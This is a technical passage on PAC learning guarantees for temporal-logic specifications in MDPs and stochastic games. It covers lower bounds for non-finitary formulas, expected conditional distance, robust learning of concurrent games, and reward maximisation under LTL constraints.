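The convergence theorem for minimax-Q assumes that training never ends, but a designer has to stop at some point and wants to know how good the policy is by then. A probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee addresses this. The designer picks an error $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$, and the guarantee gives a number $N$ such that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the algorithm needs at most $N$ samples to output a policy whose satisfaction probability is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. In a game, both satisfaction probabilities are for the worst case over the adversary's strategies. (This $\varepsilon$ is unrelated to the $\varepsilon$ that sets the discounts.) The failure probability is necessary because samples are random, and an unlucky series can lead any algorithm to a bad policy.

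$N$ may depend on the number of states and actions, the formula, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, but not on the transition probabilities, which the designer doesn't know. For an efficient PAC algorithm, $N$ is also polynomial in the number of states and actions, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$.

Convergence in the limit is a weaker property. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) defines it to mean that the values of the algorithm's output policies tend to the optimal value with probability one. The definition doesn't limit how long this takes, so the policy may still be as bad as possible after a billion steps.

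Discounted rewards allow PAC guarantees because the distant future contributes little to the return, but most LTL formulas have no point after which the future can be ignored. With a discount factor of 0.99, everything after the first 1,000 steps contributes at most 0.004% of the maximum return, so a learner only has to account for those first 1,000 steps.

### Two MDPs that look the same

Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable in all MDPs if and only if it is finitary, meaning that for some fixed H, the first H steps of any run determine whether the run satisfies the formula. The proof that non-finitary formulas are not PAC-learnable needs only two small MDPs and no adversary.

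A robot in state $g$ can press a red or a blue button. In the first MDP, red takes the robot to state $h$ with probability $p$, and blue takes it to state $q$ with probability $p$. In the second MDP, the buttons' effects are swapped. If a press has no effect, the robot stays in $g$ and can press again. It can never leave $h$ or $q$. The specification is $F\,h$.

A robot that always presses the correct button reaches $h$ with probability one, however small $p$ is, because it can keep trying, while one that always presses the wrong button ends up in $q$ with probability one. The learner doesn't know which MDP it is in, and it can learn this only from a press that moves the robot, because a press that leaves the robot in $g$ looks the same in both.

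If $p = 10^{-8}$, the chance that a million presses include an informative one is

$$1-(1-10^{-8})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.01.$$

In the other 99% of cases, the learner has a million identical observations and has to guess. Choosing between the buttons at random doesn't help. If the robot presses red with probability $x$ each time, it reaches $h$ with probability $x$ in the first MDP and $1-x$ in the second, so in one of them it succeeds at most half the time.

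For any $\varepsilon$ below 1/2, the learner therefore fails in at least one of the MDPs with probability at least $\tfrac12(1-p)^N$. A PAC guarantee requires this to be at most $\delta$, which gives

$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

For $\delta = 0.05$ and $p = 10^{-8}$, the learner needs at least 230 million presses. For $p = 10^{-10}$, it needs 23 billion. The requirement grows without limit as $p$ shrinks, so no $N$ independent of $p$ is large enough for every $p$. The argument holds even for a learner that can place the robot in any state and try any action there, because only pressing the buttons distinguishes the two MDPs.

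The safety formula $G\,\neg q$ ("always not $q$") is just as hard. The robot eventually leaves $g$ with probability one, so it avoids $q$ exactly when it reaches $h$, and each policy satisfies the two formulas with equal probability. A monitor can catch a safety violation the moment it happens, but a learner that has never seen a violation can't distinguish a harmless action from one that causes a violation once in $10^8$ tries, and over an infinite run even that small risk makes a violation certain.

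Other formulas need only different labels on the same states:

| Formula | Label in $g$ | Label in $h$ | Label in $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $F\,\text{goal}$ | road | goal | road |
| $G\,\neg\text{danger}$ | road | road | danger |
| $GF\,\text{charging}$ | charging | charging | road |
| $FG\,\text{stay}$ | stay | stay | road |

In each row the formula holds if the robot reaches $h$ and fails if it reaches $q$. Yang and colleagues show that suitable labels exist for every non-finitary formula, though some formulas need chains of states in place of $g$, $h$ and $q$. Every non-finitary formula has a trace that ends in a repeating loop, and one particular continuation would reverse the verdict after any number of repetitions. State $g$ carries the loop's labels, and the robot may wait there for any length of time. One exit continues the loop, and the other starts the continuation that reverses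 the verdict.

Alur and colleagues independently proved that no PAC algorithm exists for safety specifications as a class. Their proof uses a single safety formula, whereas Yang and colleagues' theorem applies to each formula separately, so it identifies exactly which ones are PAC-learnable.

Yang and colleagues also ran 15 combinations of reward scheme and learning algorithm on the two-button problem, including schemes from Bozkurt's and Hahn's groups. They varied $p$ from 0.1 down to 0.001 and counted a run as a success if the policy was within 0.1 of optimal. The number of samples needed for a 90% success rate rose steeply as $p$ fell. The lower bound rises from 16 to about 1,600 over the same range, and a designer who doesn't know $p$ can't tell where in that range the task falls.

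### Formulas with a deadline

If the first $H$ steps decide whether the formula holds, for a fixed $H$, very rare transitions have little effect on the probability of satisfying it. A transition with probability $10^{-8}$ occurs within 100 steps with probability at most $10^{-6}$, so a learner that never sees it misjudges any policy's probability of satisfying the formula by at most that much. Yang and colleagues turn a finitary formula into a reward over $H$ steps and apply a known PAC algorithm for such rewards. The number of samples is polynomial in the number of states and actions, but it can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula because of the automaton.

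A designer could therefore replace $F\,h$ with "reach $h$ within 1,000 steps". In the two-button problem with $p = 10^{-8}$, this deadline is so short that the best policy succeeds with a probability of about 0.00001. Every policy is within 0.01 of that, including one that always presses the wrong button, so the guarantee holds but is useless.

In 2017, Littman and colleagues proposed a variant of LTL with random deadlines. Its formula $F_{0.1}\,\text{goal}$ requires the robot to reach the goal within a time window that expires with probability 0.1 at each step, so the window lasts ten steps on average. Yang and colleagues put the reward schemes of Bozkurt's and Hahn's groups in a similar category, because with fixed discounts or stopping probabilities these schemes optimise an objective that only resembles the original formula. They conjecture that such substitute objectives are PAC-learnable,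 but that guarantee would not cover the original formula.

### Why better rewards don't remove the obstacle

Alur and colleagues prove that redesigning the discounted reward function cannot avoid this mismatch, even for a formula as simple as $F\,\text{goal}$. As with the safe and the risky route, a fast but risky policy can rank above a slow but certain one. A discount factor closer to 1 corrects the ranking, but the ranking is wrong again if the certain policy is even slower. For some sets of states and actions, every choice of rewards and discount factor ranks the policies wrongly for some transition probabilities, even if the reward can depend on the entire history.

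Average reward works better for $F\,\text{goal}$. If the agent earns 1 at every step after reaching the goal and 0 before, its average reward equals its probability of success. The same method works for safety. It fails for $GF\,\text{charging}$ if the designer wants one finite reward rule that suits every MDP. A robot that charges once every million steps satisfies the formula on every run, but a rule with little memory gives it almost the same average as a robot that never charges. A policy that results in constant charging with probability 0.99, and in no charging otherwise, therefore earns more than the robot that always satisfies the formula.

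A further problem is that, even when the optimal policies match, a learner usually ends up with a nearly optimal one. Suppose a robot must avoid danger forever and can choose between room A, which is always safe, and room B, which always leads to danger. Suppose also that the learner's estimates of the transition probabilities are off by $10^{-8}$, so that in its model each step in room A carries a $10^{-8}$ risk of danger and room B offers a $10^{-8}$ chance of permanent safety. In the model, staying in room A forever fails with probability one, so the best policy is to enter room B, which always fails in reality.

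Discounted returns don't jump like this, because a small enough error in the probabilities changes them only slightly. Alur and colleagues use this difference to rule out a class of translations. If a translation doesn't depend on the unknown probabilities and each of its steps uses a bounded number of steps of the original MDP, it can't ensure that nearly optimal policies for the discounted reward are also nearly optimal for a safety formula. So combining such a translation with a PAC algorithm for discounted rewards doesn't give a PAC guarantee for the formula. Average reward has no PAC algorithm for arbitrary MDPs either, since it can encode safety.

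### An adversary that hides the game

*PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis, 2026) describes another obstacle that arises in games. Suppose the adversary moves first, and one of its actions takes the agent straight to the target. An adversary trying to win would not choose this action, but during training it can choose it every time. The agent then wins every training game without seeing the rest of the game, however many samples it collects, and it doesn't know how to respond when the adversary chooses a different action after training.

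PAC results for games therefore assume that both players explore together during training and become opponents only afterwards. This assumption is reasonable when the designer trains the agent in a simulator and controls both players, but not when the agent learns against a real opponent, who can decide what it gets to learn. The convergence theorem for minimax-Q makes a similar assumption about exploration.

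Earlier PAC algorithms for these games let one program control both players, with all information shared. Asadi and colleagues give each player its own program. A player sees the state only on its own turns and never sees the other player's actions, although both learn when a run reaches the target. The players need less communication, but they still have to cooperate by following the prescribed learning procedure.

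### What the designer has to know in advance

Yang and colleagues' theorem rules out guarantees that hold in every MDP, but guarantees become possible if the designer knows something about the environment beforehand.

One option is to give the learner the transition graph, which shows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. This solves the two-button problem, since the graph shows which button leads to $h$, but it isn't enough in general. Suppose each button moves the robot with probability $10^{-8}$, and both can lead to $h$ or $q$. One button leads to $h$ in 60% of its moves and the other in 40%. The graph doesn't show which button is better, so the learner again has to wait for rare moves.

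A lower bound $p_{\min}$ on all non-zero transition probabilities removes this difficulty. If $p_{\min} = 0.01$ and the learner has tried an action 688 times without seeing a certain transition, the transition is probably impossible, because otherwise the chance of missing it every time would be below 0.1%. The learner can recover the graph this way and then estimate the probabilities. A bound of $10^{-8}$ would require about 690 million tries of each action for the same confidence.

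Even with a good $p_{\min}$, reaching the target may take very long. For example, a robot might have to cross a ten-state corridor in which each step forward succeeds with probability 0.1 and otherwise sends it back to the start. It needs nine successes in a row, which takes about 1.1 billion steps on average. In the worst case, the time grows exponentially with the number of states. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger's 2019 algorithm uses $p_{\min}$ or the graph to learn reachability in turn-based games. It can stop at any time and report how far from optimal its policy might be. Asadi and colleagues point out that it has no bound on the number of samples, and Yang and colleagues note that the reported error can be 1, which gives no guarantee.

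A designer may instead know the mixing time, the number of steps after which a run under a fixed policy visits states with nearly its long-run frequencies. In the two-button problem with $p = 10^{-8}$, a run needs around $10^8$ steps to settle, so a designer who knows that the environment settles within 1,000 steps can exclude such cases. An early algorithm by Fu and Topcu from 2014 has a PAC guarantee that depends on a time of this kind. (Wen and Topcu's PAC algorithm for games combines almost-sure satisfaction with maximising a reward.)

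### Expected conditional distance

Asadi and colleagues use a quantity closer to the task itself, the expected conditional distance (ECD), which measures how long the agent needs to reach the target when it plays well. For an adversary policy $\nu$, let $\text{BR}(\nu)$ be the set of the agent's best responses, the policies with the highest probability of ever reaching the target against $\nu$. Let $T(\mu,\nu)$ be the average number of steps to the target, counting only runs that reach it. Then

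$$\text{ECD} = \sup_\nu \; \inf_{\mu \in \text{BR}(\nu)} T(\mu,\nu).$$

The ECD is the longest time that any adversary policy can force when the agent answers with the fastest of its best responses.

A four-state game shows why the definition has this form. The agent starts in $s_0$, the adversary moves in $s_1$, and the other two states are the target and a dead end.

| State | Action | What follows |
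|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ (agent) | a | target (0.9) or dead end (0.1) |
| $s_0$ (agent) | b | $s_1$ |
| $s_1$ (adversary) | a | target (0.8) or dead end (0.2) |
| $s_1$ (adversary) | b | target (0.001) or $s_1$ again (0.999) |

If the adversary keeps playing b, the agent reaches the target with probability one, after 1,000 steps on average. The adversary does better with a, which limits the agent's probability of reaching the target to 0.8. Knowing this, the agent plays a in $s_0$, and the value is 0.9.

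A learner that looks only 100 steps ahead picks the wrong action for the adversary. Within 100 steps, action b leads to the target with a probability of less than 0.1, so stalling with b seems much better for the adversary than playing a, which concedes a probability of 0.8. Action a becomes the better choice only when the horizon reaches about 1,609 steps. If a designer tests the agent in long runs against the stalling adversary, going to $s_1$ always succeeds and looks better than the direct route, although its worst-case probability of success is only 0.8.

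The ECD of this game is 1,001. Against an adversary that always stalls, the agent's only best response is to go to $s_1$, which takes one step, and then wait 1,000 steps on average. Without the restriction to best responses, the agent could always take the direct route, and the distance would be 1. Asadi and colleagues consider five simpler definitions, all of which give at most 2 for this game and so don't reflect how far ahead the learner has to look.

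The ECD supplies the horizon that the formula lacks. If reaching the target takes at most $L$ steps on average, then by Markov's inequality it takes more than $L/\varepsilon$ steps with probability at most $\varepsilon$. Asadi and colleagues therefore cut off the game after

$$H = \frac{2(L+1)}{\varepsilon}$$

steps and learn the shortened game with half the permitted error. The cutoff accounts for the other half. For the four-state game and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the horizon is 20,040 steps, more than enough for the learner to notice that stalling fails.

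To learn the shortened game, the algorithm treats each combination of a state and a step number as a separate state and works backwards from the last step. At each combination, the player who moves tries every action many times and keeps one with a high success rate, while later steps follow the choices already made for them. A combination that a player hasn't visited often enough counts as a success for that player, which draws the player into unfamiliar parts of the game. Training stops when neither player discovers anything new.

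The number of samples is at most of the order of

$$\frac{|S|^3\,L^7\,|A|}{\varepsilon^{10}}$$

times a logarithmic factor, for $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions. This is the first polynomial bound for reachability in turn-based games where the players learn separately. It is also enormous. With 10 states, 2 actions, an ECD of 10 and an error of 0.1, it comes to $2 \times 10^{20}$ before logarithms and constants. A simulator that runs a billion steps per second would need over 6,000 years. The constants make this worse: inserting the actual horizon of 220 steps and the halved error gives about $4 \times 10^{23}$. For the four-state game the simple formula gives about $10^{33}$.

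These are upper limits for the worst-case game, and practical learners often need far less. Hahn and colleagues' method found optimal policies for most of its test games in seconds. But without a bound that applies to their game, designers can't tell from the training run alone that the policy is good.

The designer must also supply a bound $L$ on the ECD of a game whose probabilities are unknown, and Asadi and colleagues leave methods for estimating it to future work. They state that the ECD is finite in every game, but under their definition it can be infinite, for example when the adversary can wait in a loop for as long as it likes and then step onto the target. Waiting and then letting the agent win is a bad policy for the adversary, but the definition includes such policies, so the waiting time has no upper limit. The theorem remains valid because it assumes a finite $L$, but it doesn't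 apply to such a game.

It also does not apply directly to formulas beyond reachability. Random endings turn a parity game into a reachability game, but one with long runs. With five colours and a stopping parameter of 0.01, a run in which only colour 1 appears lasts $10^8$ steps on average. If the ECD is that large, the factor $L^7$ alone is $10^{56}$.

### Games with simultaneous moves

When both players move at once, neither alone controls which combinations of actions the learner observes. *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) solves this by having a single learner choose both players' actions during training. The learner knows the rewards and the transition graph. The main theorem covers two players with separate goals, where the learner looks for a pair of policies from which neither player gains much by deviating. An extension covers directly opposed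 players, with the same bound except for a better constant.

The word "robust" in the title refers to uncertainty about the transition probabilities. For every state and pair of actions, the algorithm counts how often each next state has followed and keeps all probability distributions close to these frequencies. After $n$ visits, the total difference may be at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{2^{|S|}-2}{\delta'}},$$

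where $\delta'$ is the failure probability allotted to this estimate. With four states, 10,000 visits and $\delta' = 0.001$, the margin is about 0.044, and halving it takes four times as many visits. The algorithm then computes policies whose guarantee holds for every game within these margins. The true game is one of them with high probability, so the guarantee carries over to it. This is no protection against an opponent who plays to mislead the learner during training, because there is no independent opponent at that stage.

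For tasks with a fixed horizon of $H$ steps and rewards of at most $R_{\max}$ per step, the number of training runs is at most of the order of

$$\frac{R_{\max}^2\,H^4\,|S|^2\,|A|}{p_{\text{reach}}\,\varepsilon^2},$$

again without logarithms. Here $|A|$ counts pairs of actions, and $p_{\text{reach}}$ is the probability with which the learner can reach even the least accessible combination of state and actions. With 10 states, 4 action pairs, 10 steps, rewards of at most 1, $p_{\text{reach}} = 0.1$ and an error of 0.1, this gives $4 \times 10^9$ runs, or $4 \times 10^{10}$ steps. Asadi and colleagues' bound for a turn-based game with 10 states, 2 actions and the same horizon is $2 \times 10^{13}$ steps, although their learners get neither the graph nor a shared controller.

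The assumption that $p_{\text{reach}}$ is positive is stronger than it looks, because it has to hold for all probabilities compatible with the graph. If a state can be reached only through a single chance transition that can't be retried, that transition could be arbitrarily unlikely, and $p_{\text{reach}}$ is zero. He and Parker's program avoids this by setting a minimum of $10^{-5}$ for every possible transition. In effect, the designer needs both the graph and a lower bound on the non-zero probabilities.

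Without a fixed horizon, the bound becomes

$$\frac{R_{\max}^2\,|S|^6\,|A|}{p_T^4\,p_{\text{reach}}\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

The new quantity $p_T$ is a lower bound on the probability that a run reaches a terminal set within $|S|$ steps, from any state. A run therefore ends within $|S|/p_T$ steps on average, and this bound replaces the horizon. With $p_T = 0.1$ and the other numbers as before, the bound on the number of runs is $4 \times 10^{13}$. The analysis considers only pairs of policies under which the run almost surely ends, so it doesn't cover an adversary that can stall forever. For a reachability task, the terminal set must also include dead ends, since otherwise every permitted policy would reach the target with probability one.

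He and Parker tested the algorithm on six small games. A game with four states and a horizon of three steps took 5.9 million training runs at an error of 0.2. The number of runs grew roughly with the fourth power of the horizon and the square of $1/\varepsilon$, which matches the bound. In a variant of the game Hide-or-Run, no policy attains the value, as in the wait-or-act game, but the algorithm returned a policy that hides with probability 0.999 and comes close to it.

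Choosing where to explore greatly reduced the number of runs needed when some states were hard to reach. In a game where the players must coordinate three times in a row, the algorithm needed 43 million runs, whereas random exploration needed 730 million. One rarely visited combination of state and actions delayed the guarantee for much of the training. In a representative training run, the policies computed from the data had a total value of 0 for about the first third of training and 1 for most of the rest. They reached the optimum of 2 only in the last few rounds before the algorithm stopped.

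## Maximising reward among policies that satisfy the formula

A designer who treats the formula as a hard constraint accepts only policies that satisfy it almost surely against every adversary. Among these, the designer wants the policy with the highest worst-case reward. If $\Pi_\varphi$ is the set of acceptable policies, the most discounted reward that the agent can guarantee is

$$\sup_{\mu \in \Pi_\varphi}\, \inf_\nu\; \mathbb{E}^{\mu,\nu}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right].$$

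The reward lost by enforcing the formula is the supremum of reward over all policies minus the supremum over policies that satisfy the formula. Depending on the game and how the designer adds up rewards, this loss can be arbitrarily small or as large as the entire reward.

### A supremum that no policy reaches

As an example, consider a game with two states, A and B, and no adversary. In A, the agent can stay for a reward of 1 or move to B for a reward of 0. From B it returns to A, again for a reward of 0. The formula $GF\,\text{B}$ requires the agent to visit B infinitely often, and the discount factor is 0.9.

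Without the formula, the agent would stay in A forever and earn 10. If it instead leaves A with probability $p$ at each step, it earns

$$V = \frac{1-p}{0.1 + 0.09\,p},$$

which is about 8.26 for $p = 0.1$, 9.81 for $p = 0.01$ and 9.98 for $p = 0.001$. For every positive $p$, the agent visits B infinitely often with probability one.

Policies that satisfy the formula can earn arbitrarily close to 10, but none earns exactly 10. A trip to B forfeits two steps' reward, which lowers the discounted total by 1.9 if the agent leaves now and by about 0.01 if it leaves in 50 steps. Delaying the first trip reduces the loss, but the agent has to go at some point. More memory doesn't help, because even a policy that remembers the entire history has to leave A at some step with positive probability.

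A safety formula can reduce the achievable reward by a fixed amount. Suppose A also has a tunnel that gives a reward of 2 per step but counts as danger. Without a formula, the agent would stay in the tunnel and receive 20. With $G\,\neg\text{danger}$, it can receive at most 10, and it cannot recover any of the difference by changing the timing of its actions.

Liveness formulas can also cause a fixed loss of reward. *Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Rabin Games with Discounted Reward* (Wen and Topcu, 2015) gives an example in which the agent chooses once between two states that it can never leave. The first gives a reward of 1 per step, the second gives none, and the formula requires infinitely many visits to the second. With a discount factor of 0.9, satisfying the formula reduces the total discounted reward by 9.

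In both examples, collecting the extra reward takes the agent to a state from which it can no longer satisfy the formula. Wen and Topcu prove that, under discounting, the formula lowers the supremum of the reward only in this way. If the agent can win almost surely from every state, the supremum stays the same, even against an adversary. In other games, the designer can first remove every state outside the almost-sure winning region and every agent action that might leave it. The best reward in the remaining game is then the supremum for the constrained problem.

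The proof uses delay. The agent follows a reward-optimal policy for its first $C$ moves and then switches for good to a policy that wins almost surely. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the switch costs at most $\varepsilon$ when

$$C > \frac{\log\big(\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/R_{\max}\big)}{\log \gamma}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards of at most 1, 44 moves are enough.

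Delay also works when the formula must hold surely, though again there may be no policy that attains the supremum. Berthon, Katoen and Winkler (2024), in *Markov Decision Processes with Sure Parity and Multiple Reachability Objectives*, describe a game show in which a contestant can roll a red die, which wins a bike half the time and otherwise allows another roll, or a green die, which ends the game with a surfboard. Because the show is live, the contestant may not roll the red die forever. With up to ten red rolls before the green one, the chance of a bike is about 0.999. Allowing more red rolls brings the chance closer to 1, but it would only equal 1 if the contestant could keep rolling without limit, which the rule forbids.

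### When the adversary controls the way back

Now let the adversary decide in B whether the run stays there or returns to A. The formula still holds, since a run that stays in B forever visits B infinitely often. But the agent can lose all future reward the first time it leaves A. An agent that leaves with probability $p$ is now sure of only

$$V = \frac{1-p}{0.1 + 0.9\,p},$$

or 4.74 for $p = 0.1$ and 9.08 for $p = 0.01$. For small $p$, the loss is about five times as large as before. The supremum is still 10, as Wen and Topcu's theorem requires, because the agent can make $p$ as small as it likes.

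Under average reward, any policy that satisfies the formula has a long-run average of 0, because it reaches B with probability one and the adversary then keeps the run there. An agent free to ignore the formula would stay in A and average 1. Discounting can make this loss small, because time in B gets little weight if it starts late enough.

If the adversary has to release the run after at most $h$ steps, the worst-case average is $(1-p)/(1+hp)$, which approaches 1 as $p$ shrinks. If it only has to release the run eventually, it can hold the run for longer each time, so that every stay in B is far longer than the whole run before it, and the average reward, defined as a lower limit, is again 0. Mayr, Schewe and colleagues (2021), in *Simple Stochastic Games with Almost-Sure Energy-Parity Objectives are in NP and coNP*, point out the same effect in games where the total reward grows without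 bound but the adversary can keep the average at zero by delaying payoffs for longer and longer.

### Good from the start or good from every state

The delay policy's weakness is that after 44 moves it follows a winning policy that ignores reward. In the two-state game, that winning policy might leave A every time it gets there and earn nothing from then on. The delay policy's guarantee covers only the return measured from the first step.

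Wen and Topcu illustrate the problem with a state $q_0$ from which the run escapes with probability 0.001 per step. It then reaches $q_1$, where the agent can collect 1 per step or go back. The formula requires infinitely many visits to $q_0$. With a discount factor of 0.9, even the best policy has a return of only about 0.09 from $q_0$, because the reward is so far away. A policy that always goes straight back and never earns anything is therefore within 0.1 of optimal from $q_0$, but it gives up almost 10 from $q_1$. (Wen and Topcu state a threshold of 0.00027 instead of 0.09, which leaves out the nearly 10% of runs that escape within 100 steps.)

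They therefore ask for policies that are nearly optimal from every state. A memoryless policy with this property is also nearly optimal from every later step of the run, since it acts the same way whenever it returns to a state. They prove that a memoryless policy loses at most $\varepsilon$ if, in every state, the probability of choosing an action that isn't reward-optimal is at most

$$p = \frac{(1-\gamma)^2\,\varepsilon}{R_{\max} - \varepsilon\,(1-\gamma)\,\gamma}.$$

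For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, this is about 0.00101. In the two-state game without an adversary, the bound is conservative, since the agent could leave A with probability 0.0053 and still lose only 0.1. When the adversary controls B, the bound is exact, because leaving A with probability 0.00101 loses 0.1 and a higher probability loses more.

For Büchi conditions, a memoryless policy of this kind always exists inside the winning region. At each step, the agent can follow a reward-optimal policy with probability $1-p$ and a winning policy otherwise. Neither policy leaves the region, and from every state the agent has a fixed positive chance of reaching an accepting state within a bounded number of steps, whatever the adversary does. The run therefore visits accepting states infinitely often with probability one, even if the reward-optimal policy alone would never visit them.

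This construction fails for formulas such as $FG\,\text{charging}$, which requires the robot to eventually stay at the charger forever. In Wen and Topcu's counterexample, recast here for the charging robot, the charger gives no reward and the workshop gives 2 per step. A memoryless robot that leaves the charger with any positive probability will leave it infinitely often, which violates the formula, so it must never leave and its total reward is 0. A robot with a counter can maximise reward for 51 steps and then return to the charger for good, which brings it within 0.1 of the supremum of 18.

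Wen and Topcu show that memoryless policies can get arbitrarily close to the supremum from every state if and only if some memoryless winning policy gives positive probability to a reward-optimal action in each of the agent's states.

### Testing whether an optimal policy exists

Sometimes the formula and the reward don't conflict, and an acceptable policy attains the supremum. Wen and Topcu test for this by deleting all actions that aren't reward-optimal and checking whether the agent can still win almost surely. If it can, the test returns a deterministic memoryless policy that is optimal for the constrained problem.

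In an MDP the test is exact. An optimal policy can't take a suboptimal action at any point it reaches with positive probability, since nothing would make up for the loss. Wen and Topcu claim that the same holds for games, and that a deterministic memoryless optimal policy therefore exists whenever any optimal policy does. This is false if the adversary can make mistakes, as the following game shows. The formula is $GF\,\text{checkpoint}$ and the discount factor is again 0.9.

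| State | Who moves | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | adversary | main road | 1 | Checkpoint |
| Crossing | adversary | side road | 1.5 | Side road |
| Checkpoint | agent | continue | 1 | Crossing |
| Side road | agent | turn back | 1 | Crossing |
| Side road | agent | detour | 0 | Checkpoint |

The value is 10 from every state, and on the side road only "turn back" is reward-optimal. After the test deletes the detour, the adversary can keep picking the side road forever so that the run never reaches the checkpoint. The test therefore reports that no optimal policy exists.

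But the agent gains an extra 0.5 each time the adversary picks the side road. An agent that takes the detour on every third visit to the side road has received this extra reward at least twice before it gives up 1. This policy needs three modes. It earns at least 10 from every state and passes the checkpoint infinitely often on every run. A memoryless agent that takes the detour with probability $p$ earns at most $10 - p$ if it starts on the side road, and one that never takes it violates the formula.

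Wen and Topcu's proof assumes that an optimal policy's remaining return always equals the value of the current state. But if the adversary makes a mistake, the agent can expect more than its guaranteed return, and it can give up the surplus to satisfy the formula and still be optimal. The test's positive answers are still reliable, but a negative answer doesn't rule out an optimal policy with memory that satisfies the formula.

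### Learning the policy when rewards and probabilities are unknown

*Probably Approximately Correct Learning in Stochastic Games with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Wen and Topcu, 2016) turns the Büchi result into a learning method. Its algorithm learns a memoryless policy that wins almost surely and is within $\varepsilon$ of the best discounted reward, provided that a deterministic Büchi automaton can express the formula and the agent can satisfy it almost surely. The journal version, *Probably Approximately Correct Learning in Adversarial Environments With Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022), has the same scope, which includes tasks such as "keep returning to the charger and never enter danger" but not $FG\,\text{stay}$.

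The algorithm builds on R-MAX, which Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2002. R-MAX explores by optimistically treating any action it has tried fewer than $m$ times in a state as if it led to the maximum reward forever. It then computes the best policy for this imagined game. That policy either does nearly as well as possible in the real game or soon leads to an action that the learner hasn't tried often enough. Each time this happens, the count for that action rises, so the learner can do badly for only a limited number of steps.

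If the learner knows the game graph, it can combine this optimism with the formula:

- Compute the almost-sure winning region from the graph and delete every agent action that might leave it.
- Run R-MAX on what remains, with all untried actions at the maximum reward.
- At each step, follow a fixed winning policy with a small probability $p$ instead of the optimistic one.

The optimistic policy changes only finitely often, and the agent follows the winning policy for its allotted share of the steps throughout. The agent therefore also satisfies the formula almost surely on the training run, even while its reward estimates are still poor.

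Here the designer needs the graph, or information that reveals it, as the two-button problem shows. The graph is also enough to enforce the formula, because almost-sure winning depends only on which transitions are possible. If the designer's graph omits a real transition with probability $10^{-8}$, the guarantee no longer holds, although the discounted reward barely changes.

Only the reward part then depends on sampling. Wen and Topcu describe their algorithm as efficient, and results for games without a formula give an idea of the scale. According to Sidford, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Discounted Stochastic Two-player Games With Near-optimal Time And Sample Complexity*, a learner that can query a simulator at any state and action needs about

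$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}$$

samples for each pair, up to logarithmic factors. That is 100,000 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and 100 million for $\gamma = 0.99$. A learner that has to travel to each state during play, as R-MAX does, needs more.

Asadi and colleagues classify Wen and Topcu's algorithm as one in which both players share all information and a single learning algorithm. An earlier method, from *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints* (2015), first computes a permissive policy, which allows several safe actions, and then learns the reward using only those actions.

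### Average reward and the memory it takes

Under average reward, only the long-run frequency of visits to B matters. In the original two-state game, where the agent can return from B at once, leaving A with probability $p$ gives an average of $(1-p)/(1+p)$, or 0.82 for $p = 0.1$ and 0.98 for $p = 0.01$. The supremum is 1, and an infinite-memory policy attains it by starting trips to B around steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. It visits B infinitely often, but the trips become so rare that they don't affect the average. With discounting, this game has no optimal policy, because every trip to B lowers the return, however late it happens.

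*Mean-Payoff-Parity and Lifting Strategies from MDPs to 2-Player Stochastic Games* (Dantam and Mayr, 2026) studies how much memory the agent needs to satisfy a parity condition and keep its average reward strictly above 0, both with probability one. The same analysis applies to any other threshold $c$ if the designer subtracts $c$ from every reward. In the two-state game, an average above 0.9 requires the probability $p$ of leaving A to be below 1/19, so a memoryless agent with $p = 0.05$ succeeds.

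In MDPs, memoryless randomised policies are always enough. A run eventually stays in an end component, where the agent can use every available transition with positive probability while strongly favouring those that yield reward. It then visits every state in the component infinitely often, including those with the largest colour.

A deterministic agent has to count steps instead. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 for each step it stays in A and loses 1,000,000 in total on each trip to B. It must stay in A for more than a million steps between trips, which takes about a million modes, although the number 1,000,000 takes only 20 binary digits to write. The memory therefore grows exponentially with the length of the game's description. A randomised agent needs no counter because it can leave A with a probability below one in a million at each step.

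Against an adversary, randomisation doesn't entirely remove the need for memory. In the smallest of Dantam and Mayr's examples, the adversary picks "low" or "high", then the agent picks "low" or "high", and this repeats forever. Each of the four picks has its own colour, in the ascending order agent's low, adversary's low, agent's high, adversary's high. The adversary's colours are good for the agent, and the agent's own are bad.

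| Adversary | Agent | Reward per round | Largest colour in the round | If this repeats forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | 1 | good | agent wins |
| low | high | 3 | bad | parity fails |
| high | low | −1 | good | average is negative |
| high | high | 1 | good | agent wins |

An agent that copies the adversary's last pick always wins, but it needs two memory modes to remember that pick. Without memory, it has no chance of winning. If it plays "high" with any positive probability, the adversary can play "low" forever, and the bad colour almost surely recurs infinitely often. If it never plays "high", the adversary can play "high" forever, which makes the average negative. A mistake that recurs forever can violate a parity condition even if it is too rare to harm the average.

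With $n$ levels instead of two, the agent needs $n$ modes. Dantam and Mayr prove that this is also the worst case: one mode for each good colour is always enough, if the agent can randomise. (They call even colours good, so they count the even ones.)

| Policy | Modes in MDPs | Modes in games |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | exponentially many | at most doubly exponentially many |
| Randomised | 1 | one per good colour |

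The randomised policy for games uses what Dantam and Mayr call a probabilistic clock. If the largest colour is good, the agent alternates between two phases. In the first, it plays mainly for reward, but with a small probability it heads for the largest colour wherever it has a chance of reaching it. At every step, the phase also ends with a tiny probability. If the agent is then in a part of the game where the adversary can keep it away from the largest colour, it switches to a winning policy for that part of the game, which has at least one fewer colour.

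The adversary may interrupt the second phase by letting the run leave while the total reward is still negative. The expected loss from an interruption is bounded, so a long enough first phase makes up for it. A counter could time that phase but might need a huge number of modes. The clock needs only one extra mode and a very small probability, which must be precise enough to balance gains and losses.

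### Exactly at the threshold

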